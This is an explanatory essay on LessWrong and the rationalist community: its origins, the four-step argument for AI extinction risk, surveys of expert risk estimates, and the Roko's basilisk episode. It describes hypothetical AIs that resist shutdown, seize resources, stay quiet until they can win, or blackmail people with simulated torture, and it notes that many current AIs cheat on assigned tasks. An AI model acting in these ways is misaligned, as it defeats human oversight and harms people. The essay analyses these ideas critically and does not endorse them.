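# LessWrong, the Rationalist Community and the Fear of AI

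## The rationalist community and its argument about AI

The rationalist community is a loose movement that formed in the late 2000s around a handful of blogs, especially the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to notice and correct errors in their own thinking, using tools from probability theory and the psychology of bias. (They have no connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes.) They were among the first to argue at length that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The movement is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses, and it overlaps heavily with the professional field of AI safety.

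### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with two main writers, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI that became the community's shared reading. In February 2009 he moved the essays to a new site, LessWrong, where others could also post, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Many newcomers then came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of serial fiction that Yudkowsky published from 2010 to 2015 and that pointed readers to LessWrong posts. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. In the 2024 survey it was still the most common answer, at 22 percent.

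Several institutions have close ties to the forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, researched how to make very capable AI safe for most of its history and now campaigns for a halt to its development. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, runs workshops that teach reasoning techniques. Effective altruism is a related movement whose followers try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander publishes essays on AI, medicine, politics and many other subjects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It succeeded an earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, and has become the community's second meeting place.

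### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky started out wanting superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, as soon as anyone could build it. In *Sites*, an email about his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. Futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, after which, he held, prediction was futile. By the first day of 2000, he had a target date of 2010. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a book-length plan in which an open-source AI project would start an industry and carry it through to the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a new institution for the purpose, and the Singularity Institute followed that July. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky and his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins set it up to accelerate progress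 toward smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that a mind more intelligent than humans would also be more moral.

That assumption gave way slowly. By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI", his early name for what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. But he regarded it as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he described what changed his view. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection and treating the two as opposites. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a mindless device that forced certain outcomes to happen. He saw that all three restrict the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The intelligent sort contains a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes, which economists call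 a utility function. The model doesn't determine the ranking, so the same machinery with a different ranking would steer the world toward different outcomes.

He then concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Five days after that essay he published another, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), about what the discovery had felt like. He had always worn a seat belt, he wrote, because he knew that he could die, but he had never quite believed that the future could. What he grasped in late 2002 was that "Nature was allowed to kill me". A decent person who ran the best project on offer, and who had excellent arguments for taking the risk, could still destroy everyone. The only safe rule would have been to stop until he knew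 that the ground was solid. He blamed the six lost years on his own failure to change his mind, and he dated his training as a rationalist from that moment. In his telling, then, the fear of AI and the project of better thinking have a single origin, which helps to explain why a forum about bias has always had so much AI in it. (There was a practical motive too: he hoped that people who learned to reason well would give money to his institute.)

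This account may not be fully reliable. Both essays date from 2008, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One commenter who remembered the period thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier. MIRI gives only a range, 2000 to 2003. The emails of 1996 and 2000 are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, and they clearly show his original views.

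### The argument in four steps

The community's argument for worrying about AI builds on the idea of an optimizer that could have any goal. Members word the argument differently, but it usually has four steps. Several of the objections below appear in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), where Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, lists reasons for and against each of his own forecasts.

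1. Intelligence gives power. Humans dominate other animals through their brains more than their muscles, and a digital mind could have advantages that no brain has. MIRI lists several: it could carry out much longer chains of steps in a short time, hold more in memory, grow larger than a skull allows and copy itself onto new hardware. The usual objection is that cleverness alone does not run experiments, build factories or satisfy regulators, so that even a brilliant AI might gain influence slowly.

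2. A capable system can have almost any goal. One illustration that appeared on LessWrong takes a superintelligence and adds a gnome at the start of its decision procedure, who changes every instruction to maximize value into an instruction to minimize it. The second machine is as clever as the first and does the opposite. Against this, one reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that many minds, his own included, are not optimizers of this sort, and that nobody is obliged to build one.

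3. Most goals conflict with human survival. Whatever a system is after, it will usually do better with more energy and material, and worse if people switch it off. Its designers cannot write down everything that people care about, so they give it an approximation, and MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* argues that a system with an incomplete objective will likely end up with incentives that clash catastrophically with what people want. Critics reply that today's language models have absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing, and behave in a friendlier way than the theory led anyone to expect.

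4. There may be no second try. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but an AI that had outgrown human control would not let anyone repair it. The step is most worrying if AI can speed up its own improvement, since the passage from harmless to unstoppable might then be short. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated exactly this in late 2008, with Hanson on the doubting side. A common answer is that some flawed AI would probably blunder first, and that a disaster of ordinary size would frighten governments into acting.

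If correct, some of these objections would be more reassuring than others. Slow diffusion would give people time to prepare, but it would only postpone the danger. Alexander himself notes a weakness in the hope for an early blunder, which is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would keep quiet until it could win. He gives even odds that some AI disaster will frighten the public as much as the September 11 attacks did before humans lose the ability to stop an AI that wants them gone.

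The objection to the third step is the most serious, because it rests on evidence that did not exist when Yudkowsky wrote. Alexander points to research in which training a model toward good or bad conduct in a few respects seemed to shift the rest of its conduct the same way, as if "good by human standards" were one direction that a developer could push in. But he also notes that many AIs already cheat on the tasks they are given. He puts the chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent. MIRI, starting from much the same steps, calls extinction the default outcome. The four steps show how things could go wrong, and most of the disagreement inside the community is about how likely that is.

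### Probabilities, updates and odd conclusions

Members habitually state their beliefs as probabilities, and two terms from this practice have spread well beyond the community. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach or pass human ability. "P(doom)" is the probability a person gives that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Alexander's forecasts on Astral Codex Ten illustrate both. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. In the scenario he considers most likely, it arrives in 2031, so one person's timeline can yield two different dates. His P(doom) is 20 percent. If the first uncontrollable AIs spare humanity, he sees a further 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as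 a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way. Many writers count such a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe, as they do extinction. By that definition, the same beliefs could produce a P(doom) of 44 percent (20 percent, plus 30 percent of the remaining 80). Two people who quote different numbers may therefore differ more in how they define doom than in what they expect to happen.

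A second habit is "updating", which means changing a belief by as much as new evidence warrants. Bayes' theorem, the formula in probability theory for doing this, is almost an emblem of LessWrong. In practice, updating is messier. Alexander thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, and he observes that this should lower his P(doom) to perhaps 12 percent, but he keeps it at 20. He gives reasonable grounds for this. A pause might only delay disaster, and pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway. But he concedes that he may simply be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. He describes another of his estimates as a "hand-wavey" multiplication of earlier ones. The figures are best read as summaries of judgment that a reader can dispute.

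The third habit is a willingness to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Alexander gives a 66 percent chance that the arrival of superintelligence is closely connected to the universe being a computer simulation. He reasons that advanced civilizations would run many simulations of their past and would favor the most pivotal period, so anyone who seems to live just before superintelligence should suspect that they are in a simulation. His list of arguments against the idea begins with "Too weird," but members tend to think that strangeness is weak evidence of falsehood. That attitude also makes them more willing than most people to hear out the argument about AI.

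Rationalists have tested whether their own values are consistent. The 2024 LessWrong survey hid a set of questions that asked people to trade several goods, including IQ points and dollars, against one another in a circle. Someone with consistent values would end up where they started, but anyone else could in principle lose money on every lap. One participant commented that the results reflected poorly on the group.

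### Who the members are

That survey, which a volunteer runs, drew 279 people, down from 558 the year before and 3,083 at its peak in 2016. The organizer attributed the latest drop partly to weak publicity, so the count is a poor guide to the size of the community. The average respondent was 32 years old. About 92 percent gave their sex at birth as male, and half lived in the United States. About 58 percent worked or studied in computing, including 15 percent in AI itself. From a list of political labels, 36 percent chose liberal, 28 percent libertarian, 18 percent social democrat and 5 percent conservative.

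Astral Codex Ten reaches many more people. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post, compares their answers with those of the American public. The respondents were 88 percent male, with an average age of about 38, compared with 50 for the public. Some 65 percent leaned Democratic and 10 percent Republican, compared with 28 and 26 percent of the public, which included many independents. Respondents varied widely in how much they worried about AI. The post warns that AI wrote much of the code behind the analysis. The respondents' average age is also approximate, because the blog's public data file rounds ages to the nearest ten years.

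Both surveys describe only the people who chose to fill them in, who may be keener or have more free time than those who did not. Alexander calls his readers "a selected population". The LessWrong organizer raised a related difficulty with the example of a push-up club. Its members can probably do more push-ups than other people, but perhaps only because people who like push-ups join and stay. This kind of selection effect makes it harder to show that the community made its members anxious or rational, since anxious or rational people may have been more likely to join.

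It is also unclear who counts as a member. Some LessWrong users read only the posts about AI, while others skip them all. In the 2016 survey, about 22 percent of respondents called themselves effective altruists, but many effective altruists have never considered themselves rationalists. People on the edges of the community call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", and some who left after coming to see it as dogmatic or cult-like call themselves "post-rationalist". The survey's organizer also invites rationalist-adjacent people to take part, partly because they make a useful control group.

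## How AI became the community's main concern

Yudkowsky had decided by about 2003 that AI was the greatest danger, but many of the people his essays attracted feared other things more. LessWrong's early surveys are a rough record of this. *2011 Survey Results*, the organizer's summary of the forum's second survey, covers 1,090 people and lists the existential risks they feared most. A year later, 1,195 people took the next survey, which included a question about which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. The community called an AI whose goals conflict with human ones "unfriendly AI".

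| Disaster chosen | Votes in 2011 | Votes in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

AI came second in 2011, with 16.5 percent of respondents, and third in 2012, with 13.5 percent. The two kinds of pandemic together received 371 votes in 2012, more than twice AI's total. One respondent that year described LessWrong as a site where AI theorists and people interested in social skills failed to notice each other.

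The 2012 wording probably understates the worry about AI somewhat. In 2011 the median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who answered said 2150 or later. Someone who expected it that late could think AI was the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still expect a pandemic to come first. The 90 percent threshold also excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Even so, these figures don't suggest a group preoccupied with AI.

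In the 2011 survey, 43 respondents were involved in AI, about 4 percent. In the much smaller 2024 survey the share was 15 percent, but that was still only about 42 people. Most of the other respondents had left the community or stopped filling in surveys, which can make a community look much more focused on AI even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

### How the view could spread

The most obvious explanation is that the essays persuaded people, and there is some evidence for this. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined how long respondents had been on LessWrong, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their karma (the points readers award to posts and comments) into a measure of attachment to the site. Among 822 respondents, those who scored higher were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the top risk. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought a great catastrophe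 more likely.

This pattern could mean that the essays persuaded people, or that people who already found the argument gripping read more of it and stayed longer. The essays didn't persuade everyone who read them. Some 420 respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 180 in the whole survey named AI. Even if all 180 were heavy readers, 57 percent of the heavy readers named something else. One member thought this reflected badly on the Singularity Institute. Another replied that if nearly everyone had named AI, outsiders would have called it groupthink.

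There is somewhat better evidence that LessWrong recruited like-minded readers. Between 2009 and 2011 the number of survey respondents grew more than sixfold, yet most of the average probabilities they gave, on questions from God to life on other planets, changed by only a percentage point or two. If LessWrong changed minds slowly, so many newcomers should have pulled the averages toward the views of the general public. Either the newcomers already agreed with the old members when they arrived, or they converted very quickly. Where they came from suggests that they already agreed. Nearly a quarter came through other blogs, and the blog that sent the most was Common Sense Atheism.

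The people who stayed also set the site's tone. More than half of the people who took the 2012 survey had not taken the previous one. But about three-quarters of those who had written for the site's main section had taken it, compared with about a quarter of the silent readers.

There is less evidence about the influence of friends. In the 2011 survey, 121 respondents had found LessWrong through a friend and 231 had been to a meetup. The organizer of the 2012 survey knew people who had arranged their lives around the community but had never filled in a survey, because they met the others in person or in a chat channel. Friends and housemates should influence these members most, but the surveys miss them. Living with people who expect a catastrophe probably makes the expectation feel more normal, but nobody has measured by how much.

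Trust in respected members is easier to observe. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small, invitation-only Summit on Existential Security for leaders in the field, and in February 2026 it surveyed the attendees. A critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, recommended memos by central figures in that cluster, and then presented the survey results as what leaders think. The organizer replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Both may be right, since the guests could have deferred to the same central figures for years before the summit.

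Deference can also push estimates down. In a 2021 discussion among people who work on AI risk, one participant admitted to unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities of rapid AI progress when talking to people who might be put off by high ones.

In 2012, surveyed members gave an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and CFAR, but at least three-quarters gave nothing, so a few large donors must account for most of the money. Donations on that scale were too small for salaries to explain anyone's belief in AI risk. By 2026, the summit's attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not funding. A believer can now have a career in AI safety, and may have to give it up if they stop believing. This gives people in the field an incentive to keep their opinion, although it explains little about how they formed it.

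Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined several of these routes together in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They described the overlapping circles of effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and existential risk as a single "epistemic community", a network whose members share both values and standards of evidence. They looked at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, the forums and career advice bring in newcomers, who produce forecasts and research that make the cause look more substantial to the next recruits. Members then carry the ideas into jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

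This is a plausible description of how the community reproduces itself, but a close reading of four chosen activities can show that a channel exists without showing how many people changed their minds because of it. Without a comparison group, it is also difficult to say what is peculiar to AI safety, since most academic fields have career advice, prizes and a shared idea of good evidence.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on making AI safe and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are familiar engineering problems. They link the emphasis on extinction to rationalism and effective altruism in particular. Their review leaves out LessWrong and similar forums, however, so it is more informative about other safety researchers than about this community.

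A simpler alternative to these social explanations is that AI improved. The summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That is nearly half a century earlier than the 2011 median for the Singularity, though the two events are not the same. People who never visited LessWrong also moved their forecasts earlier, and a member who read the news could have done so without deferring to anyone.

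### Estimates from inside the field

Surveys of people who work on AI risk produce high estimates of that risk, but the estimates vary a good deal depending on who answers. In 2021 a MIRI employee wrote to about 117 such people, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40 percent.

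Another survey from around that time asked 75 people about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI in general, including deliberate misuse. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent. These estimates were lower than those in the other survey, although they should have been higher because the question covered more ways for things to go wrong.

The people who ran the two surveys publicly discussed why the results differed. Part of the difference came from the number of respondents who worked at MIRI, which was 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. MIRI respondents averaged 80 percent on the question about unintended behavior, compared with about 21 percent for those from OpenAI. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the first survey's median was still 26 percent after removing MIRI respondents and everyone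 who gave no affiliation. The answer format may also have mattered. The second survey's list of answers had fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90, which could have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal.

The most recent survey, from February 2026, covers the 59 summit attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

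The question behind the 25 percent figure did not mention AI, so the figure should not be reported as the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent was thinking mostly of indirect routes, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction itself below 10 percent and was more worried about disempowerment. Attendees also disagreed about which AI danger deserved more effort. About 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, but on average the attendees leaned slightly toward less work on AI systems taking over by themselves.

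In 2011, LessWrong's respondents gave, on average, a 32 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. The summit's average is only two points higher, though the comparison is loose because it concerns a different outcome and a much more specialized group. So the early members may have been nearly as gloomy about the century as today's leaders are, and the bigger change may be in what they expect to go wrong.

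### Estimates from other AI researchers

The usual comparison is with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

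Critics think the survey leaned toward alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this case, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, 15 percent of those contacted took part, and about 95 percent of those who started finished. Her best evidence is that people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

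People who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, which is a good reply to the charge that people already worried about AI produced the result. But it also raises doubts about what the result means, since five percent may be what a cautious person says about any strange possibility they can't rule out. Grace treats the numbers as rough guesses, useful mainly against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

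A very different figure became prominent in 2026, when Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* that 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry ("AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", April 21). The number comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into up to three categories each.

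Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. The most common concern, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) were counted separately, though some of these would have counted as the same fear under the 2023 question. Even together, these five categories come to at most 12 percent, so most researchers put something else first.

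The figure does not show that the other 97 percent are unworried. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* makes that mistake in its headline, and the London team came close to it in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and mass unemployment a 60 percent chance could reasonably write "jobs". The 3 percent and the 5 percent can both be accurate because they are answers to different questions.

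The London survey is weaker evidence of what the field thinks. The team wrote to 99,516 authors, of whom 7.6 percent started the survey and about 4.3 percent were included in the final data. It also ran in June and July 2024, so the opinions in the *Nature* article were nearly two years old. One comparison between respondents is still useful. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Much of the disagreement about danger may be disagreement about whether such systems will ever exist.

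People who know the argument better also tend to worry more about AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study, and those who knew the safety literature best were the most concerned. Reading it may lead people to worry, or worried people may be the ones who read it, the same ambiguity as with the readers of the Sequences. By Intelligibberish's account, the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the third step of the community's argument. Still, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who did not know the term.

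More recent surveys suggest considerable concern, but their questions were different. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. The sample was small, and these plausibility ratings can't be read as probabilities.

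The 2023 survey therefore remains the standard reference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used it, comparing the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models asked the same question. Rethink Priorities cites an earlier study in which members of the public named possible causes of human extinction in their own words. About 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

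### How selection alone could produce the gap

Suppose 10,000 graduates are choosing careers. 8,000 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, 1,500 at 10 percent and 500 at 50 percent. The average estimate is 4.8 percent and the median is 1 percent.

Now suppose that people who worry more are more likely to work on the problem. AI safety attracts 0.1 percent of the calm group, 2 percent of the middle group and 20 percent of the most worried. That gives 8, 30 and 100 people, a workforce of 138. Their median estimate is 50 percent and their average is about 38 percent. That average is about eight times the average among the graduates they came from, even though there has been no persuasion, groupthink, deference or funding pressure.

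The same thing can happen in the other direction. If 5 percent of the calm graduates, 4 percent of the middle group and 1 percent of the most worried join companies that build AI, the companies hire 400, 60 and 5 people from these groups. Their average estimate is 2.7 percent. A survey would find a very large gap between the two professions, and each might blame it on the other's ignorance or self-interest.

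These numbers are invented, and the real process surely involves some persuasion too, but strong selection occurs. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, for example, the people who chose to attend had a median estimate between 40 and 60 percent.

None of this shows whether the worried graduates are right, because the calculation didn't use the true risk. With the same starting opinions and career choices, the safety workforce would be just as worried whether that risk was 1 percent or 50 percent. An outsider should therefore not count the 138 as independent evidence for a high estimate. But it would be equally mistaken to dismiss the estimate because worried people sought out the job. People who correctly think earthquakes are dangerous, for example, are probably more likely to become seismologists.

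## Roko's basilisk, 2010

LessWrong's members still disagreed about which catastrophe to fear most when an incident on the forum convinced many outsiders that the community was terrified of AI. On July 23, 2010, a user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not done enough to bring it about. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for about five years. The ban made the argument famous, although most members who read it rejected it.

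A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In David Langford's 1988 science-fiction story "BLIT", the word means an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. A commenter noticed that Roko's idea resembled such an image, since Roko had claimed that merely thinking about the idea put a person at risk.

### How the threat would reach people alive now

Roko's AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't speak to anyone alive now to make a threat, as an ordinary blackmailer would. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle, to explain how the AI might still seem to threaten them.

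Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting each other. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice among specialists, a player should choose the action with the best effects. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow the theory both defect and get $1 each.

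Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that gives this answer. Its followers choose as if they were deciding for every accurate copy of their own reasoning. The players only have to predict each other very well, not influence each other, so in principle they could live centuries apart. LessWrong's members call this kind of bargain "acausal trade".

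Roko turned the trade into blackmail. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. People build a superintelligence that wants what is best for humanity. Some 150,000 people die every day, so it would prefer that they had built it sooner.
2. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict it. If they expect it to punish those who held back, they have a reason to do more.
3. It may therefore have committed itself to punishing them, because otherwise an accurate prediction would not frighten anyone.
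4. The threat works only on people who have thought of it. Anyone who has never heard of the idea is safe.

Many of the victims would be dead by then, so the AI would have to run a detailed simulation of each one and make the simulation suffer. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, many of the people upset by the idea believed that a sufficiently accurate copy of them would be them. Someone who doesn't believe this has much less to fear, though they might still feel sorry for the copy.

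The original threat was narrower than the version that became famous. Roko was writing about people who donated to prevent human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income, and he suggested that the less generous half might be punished. People who ignored the problem altogether could expect paradise. The day before, he had written about altruists who felt guilty for neglecting their loved ones, so the basilisk was partly a worry about how much a conscientious donor owes. He also suggested that donors could escape punishment by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to the cause. Under an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky favored, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win.

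Roko wanted Yudkowsky's institute to abandon its plan for an AI that would act on an idealized version of humanity's wishes, because he thought such an AI might behave like this. He was not raising money for the institute. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

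### Why the argument fails

The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing anyone. Its victims have already made their choices, and torturing them would only use up resources. This objection is conclusive if the AI follows causal decision theory, but weaker if the AI keeps commitments that are no longer useful. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that it is also weaker under theories like his own, which recommend cooperating with a copy of oneself.

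But even an AI that could keep such commitments would do better to bluff, so that people believed in the punishment and it didn't have to spend resources carrying it out. To rule out a bluff, a person would need to know in great detail how the AI made decisions. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose. The objection is hard to answer because it assumes only that people can't work out the thoughts of a machine far more intelligent than they are.

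People can also refuse to give in. If the AI can predict that someone will ignore all threats, it has no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky has described a policy that makes threats unprofitable in a simpler game, where two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If the other player demanded $6 when a fair share is $5, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and would do better to ask for a fair share.

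This defense assumes that people can keep to their policy when frightened. It also assumes that the AI punishes only when punishment is useful, so it would not stop an AI that tortured people out of spite. Finally, it assumes that the AI can predict people well, but an AI that couldn't would probably be unable to make copies that counted as those people. LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has formally shown how an agent could accept every good bargain and still be immune to blackmail.

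Another objection is that one can imagine countless other AIs, including one that punishes everyone who helped build it. Let *p* be the probability of an AI that punishes people for not helping, *q* the probability of one that punishes them for helping, and *H* the harm from either punishment. Helping then reduces a person's expected harm by (*p* − *q*) × *H*. If the two probabilities are equal, the reduction is zero, however severe the punishment.

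The two probabilities may not be equal. An AI can achieve most goals more easily if it exists, so it might be more likely to favor its helpers than its opponents. If *H* is enormous, even a tiny difference could matter. The objection therefore also depends on the assumption that people today can't tell which probability is larger. That seems reasonable for machines that nobody has designed. Roko accepted a version of this objection in 2020.

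### The ban and Yudkowsky's explanation

Yudkowsky's reply to the post began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He wrote, partly in capital letters, that a superintelligence could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant AIs that motive, although he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them in such detail knew enough to do so.

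Yudkowsky then deleted the post and the discussion beneath it. Roko removed the rest of his own contributions and left the site. Moderators continued to delete comments about the basilisk. One angry user threatened to make the end of the world very slightly more likely each time they censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation. Yudkowsky did not give in. In late 2012 or early 2013 he opened a Reddit thread for open discussion of the subject, but LessWrong did not lift its ban until October 2015.

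Yudkowsky's later explanation relied on the idea of an information hazard, which is information that can do harm by becoming known, such as instructions for making a dangerous weapon. A basilisk is an information hazard that harms the person who learns it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed Roko's version, because an AI that acted on humanity's idealized wishes would obviously not torture people. But he feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the idea could get its readers tortured, had immediately posted it on the public internet. He came to regard shouting at Roko as foolish and deleting the post as a huge mistake.

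Most of this is consistent with what he wrote in 2010, but he was more alarmed then than his later account suggests. His first reply referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". In the notice that replaced the post, he wrote that he hoped the ideas in it were false, which people don't usually say about ideas they consider obviously false. He probably did reject Roko's version of the AI while being unsure about the wider class of threats, but readers in 2010 could not easily have seen that distinction.

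The ban was also a badly designed precaution. The deleted discussions were mostly counterarguments, so anyone who had read the post and was worried by it could no longer find the reasons not to worry.

### The evidence of harm

The story that the basilisk caused nervous breakdowns can be traced to one sentence by Roko, who wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute was worried about the possibility "to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted the sentence in his reply. His deletion notice, which RationalWiki reproduces, then alleged "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He gave no names or numbers. He may have heard from people privately, or he may have been thinking only of Roko's remark.

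The claim grew as other people repeated it. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* reported that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. An online encyclopedia's entry on LessWrong later said that Yudkowsky had blamed the idea for nervous breakdowns. Of the entry's three sources, one did not mention breakdowns, one called them a rumor and one contained the *Slate* sentence. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* mistakenly attributes Roko's sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky, so the forum's founder seems to vouch for them.

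Two people close to the events are known to have described their own distress, and neither described a breakdown. One is the person Roko apparently meant, who sent a statement years later through another member. This person had been a visiting fellow at the institute in 2009 and 2010, and had felt anxious about acausal blackmail and related ideas, though not about the basilisk in particular. The anxiety began before the fellowship and later faded, and an observer would have noticed little unusual. The post can't have caused the nightmares, since Roko mentioned them in it.

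The other account comes from Roko, who wrote a few months after leaving, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He regretted having come across the subject of the Singularity at all and thought he had exposed himself to something like a 1 in 500 chance of great harm. He was clearly distressed, but he had also just been publicly humiliated, so it is hard to tell how much of his distress came from the ideas themselves.

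Some readers also wrote to RationalWiki for help because they could not discuss their fears on LessWrong. They were frightened even though they knew the idea was silly. The letters are private and nobody has said how many there were, but the editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk reported that the letters stopped once it was online. If so, publishing counterarguments may have helped these readers more than preventing discussion did.

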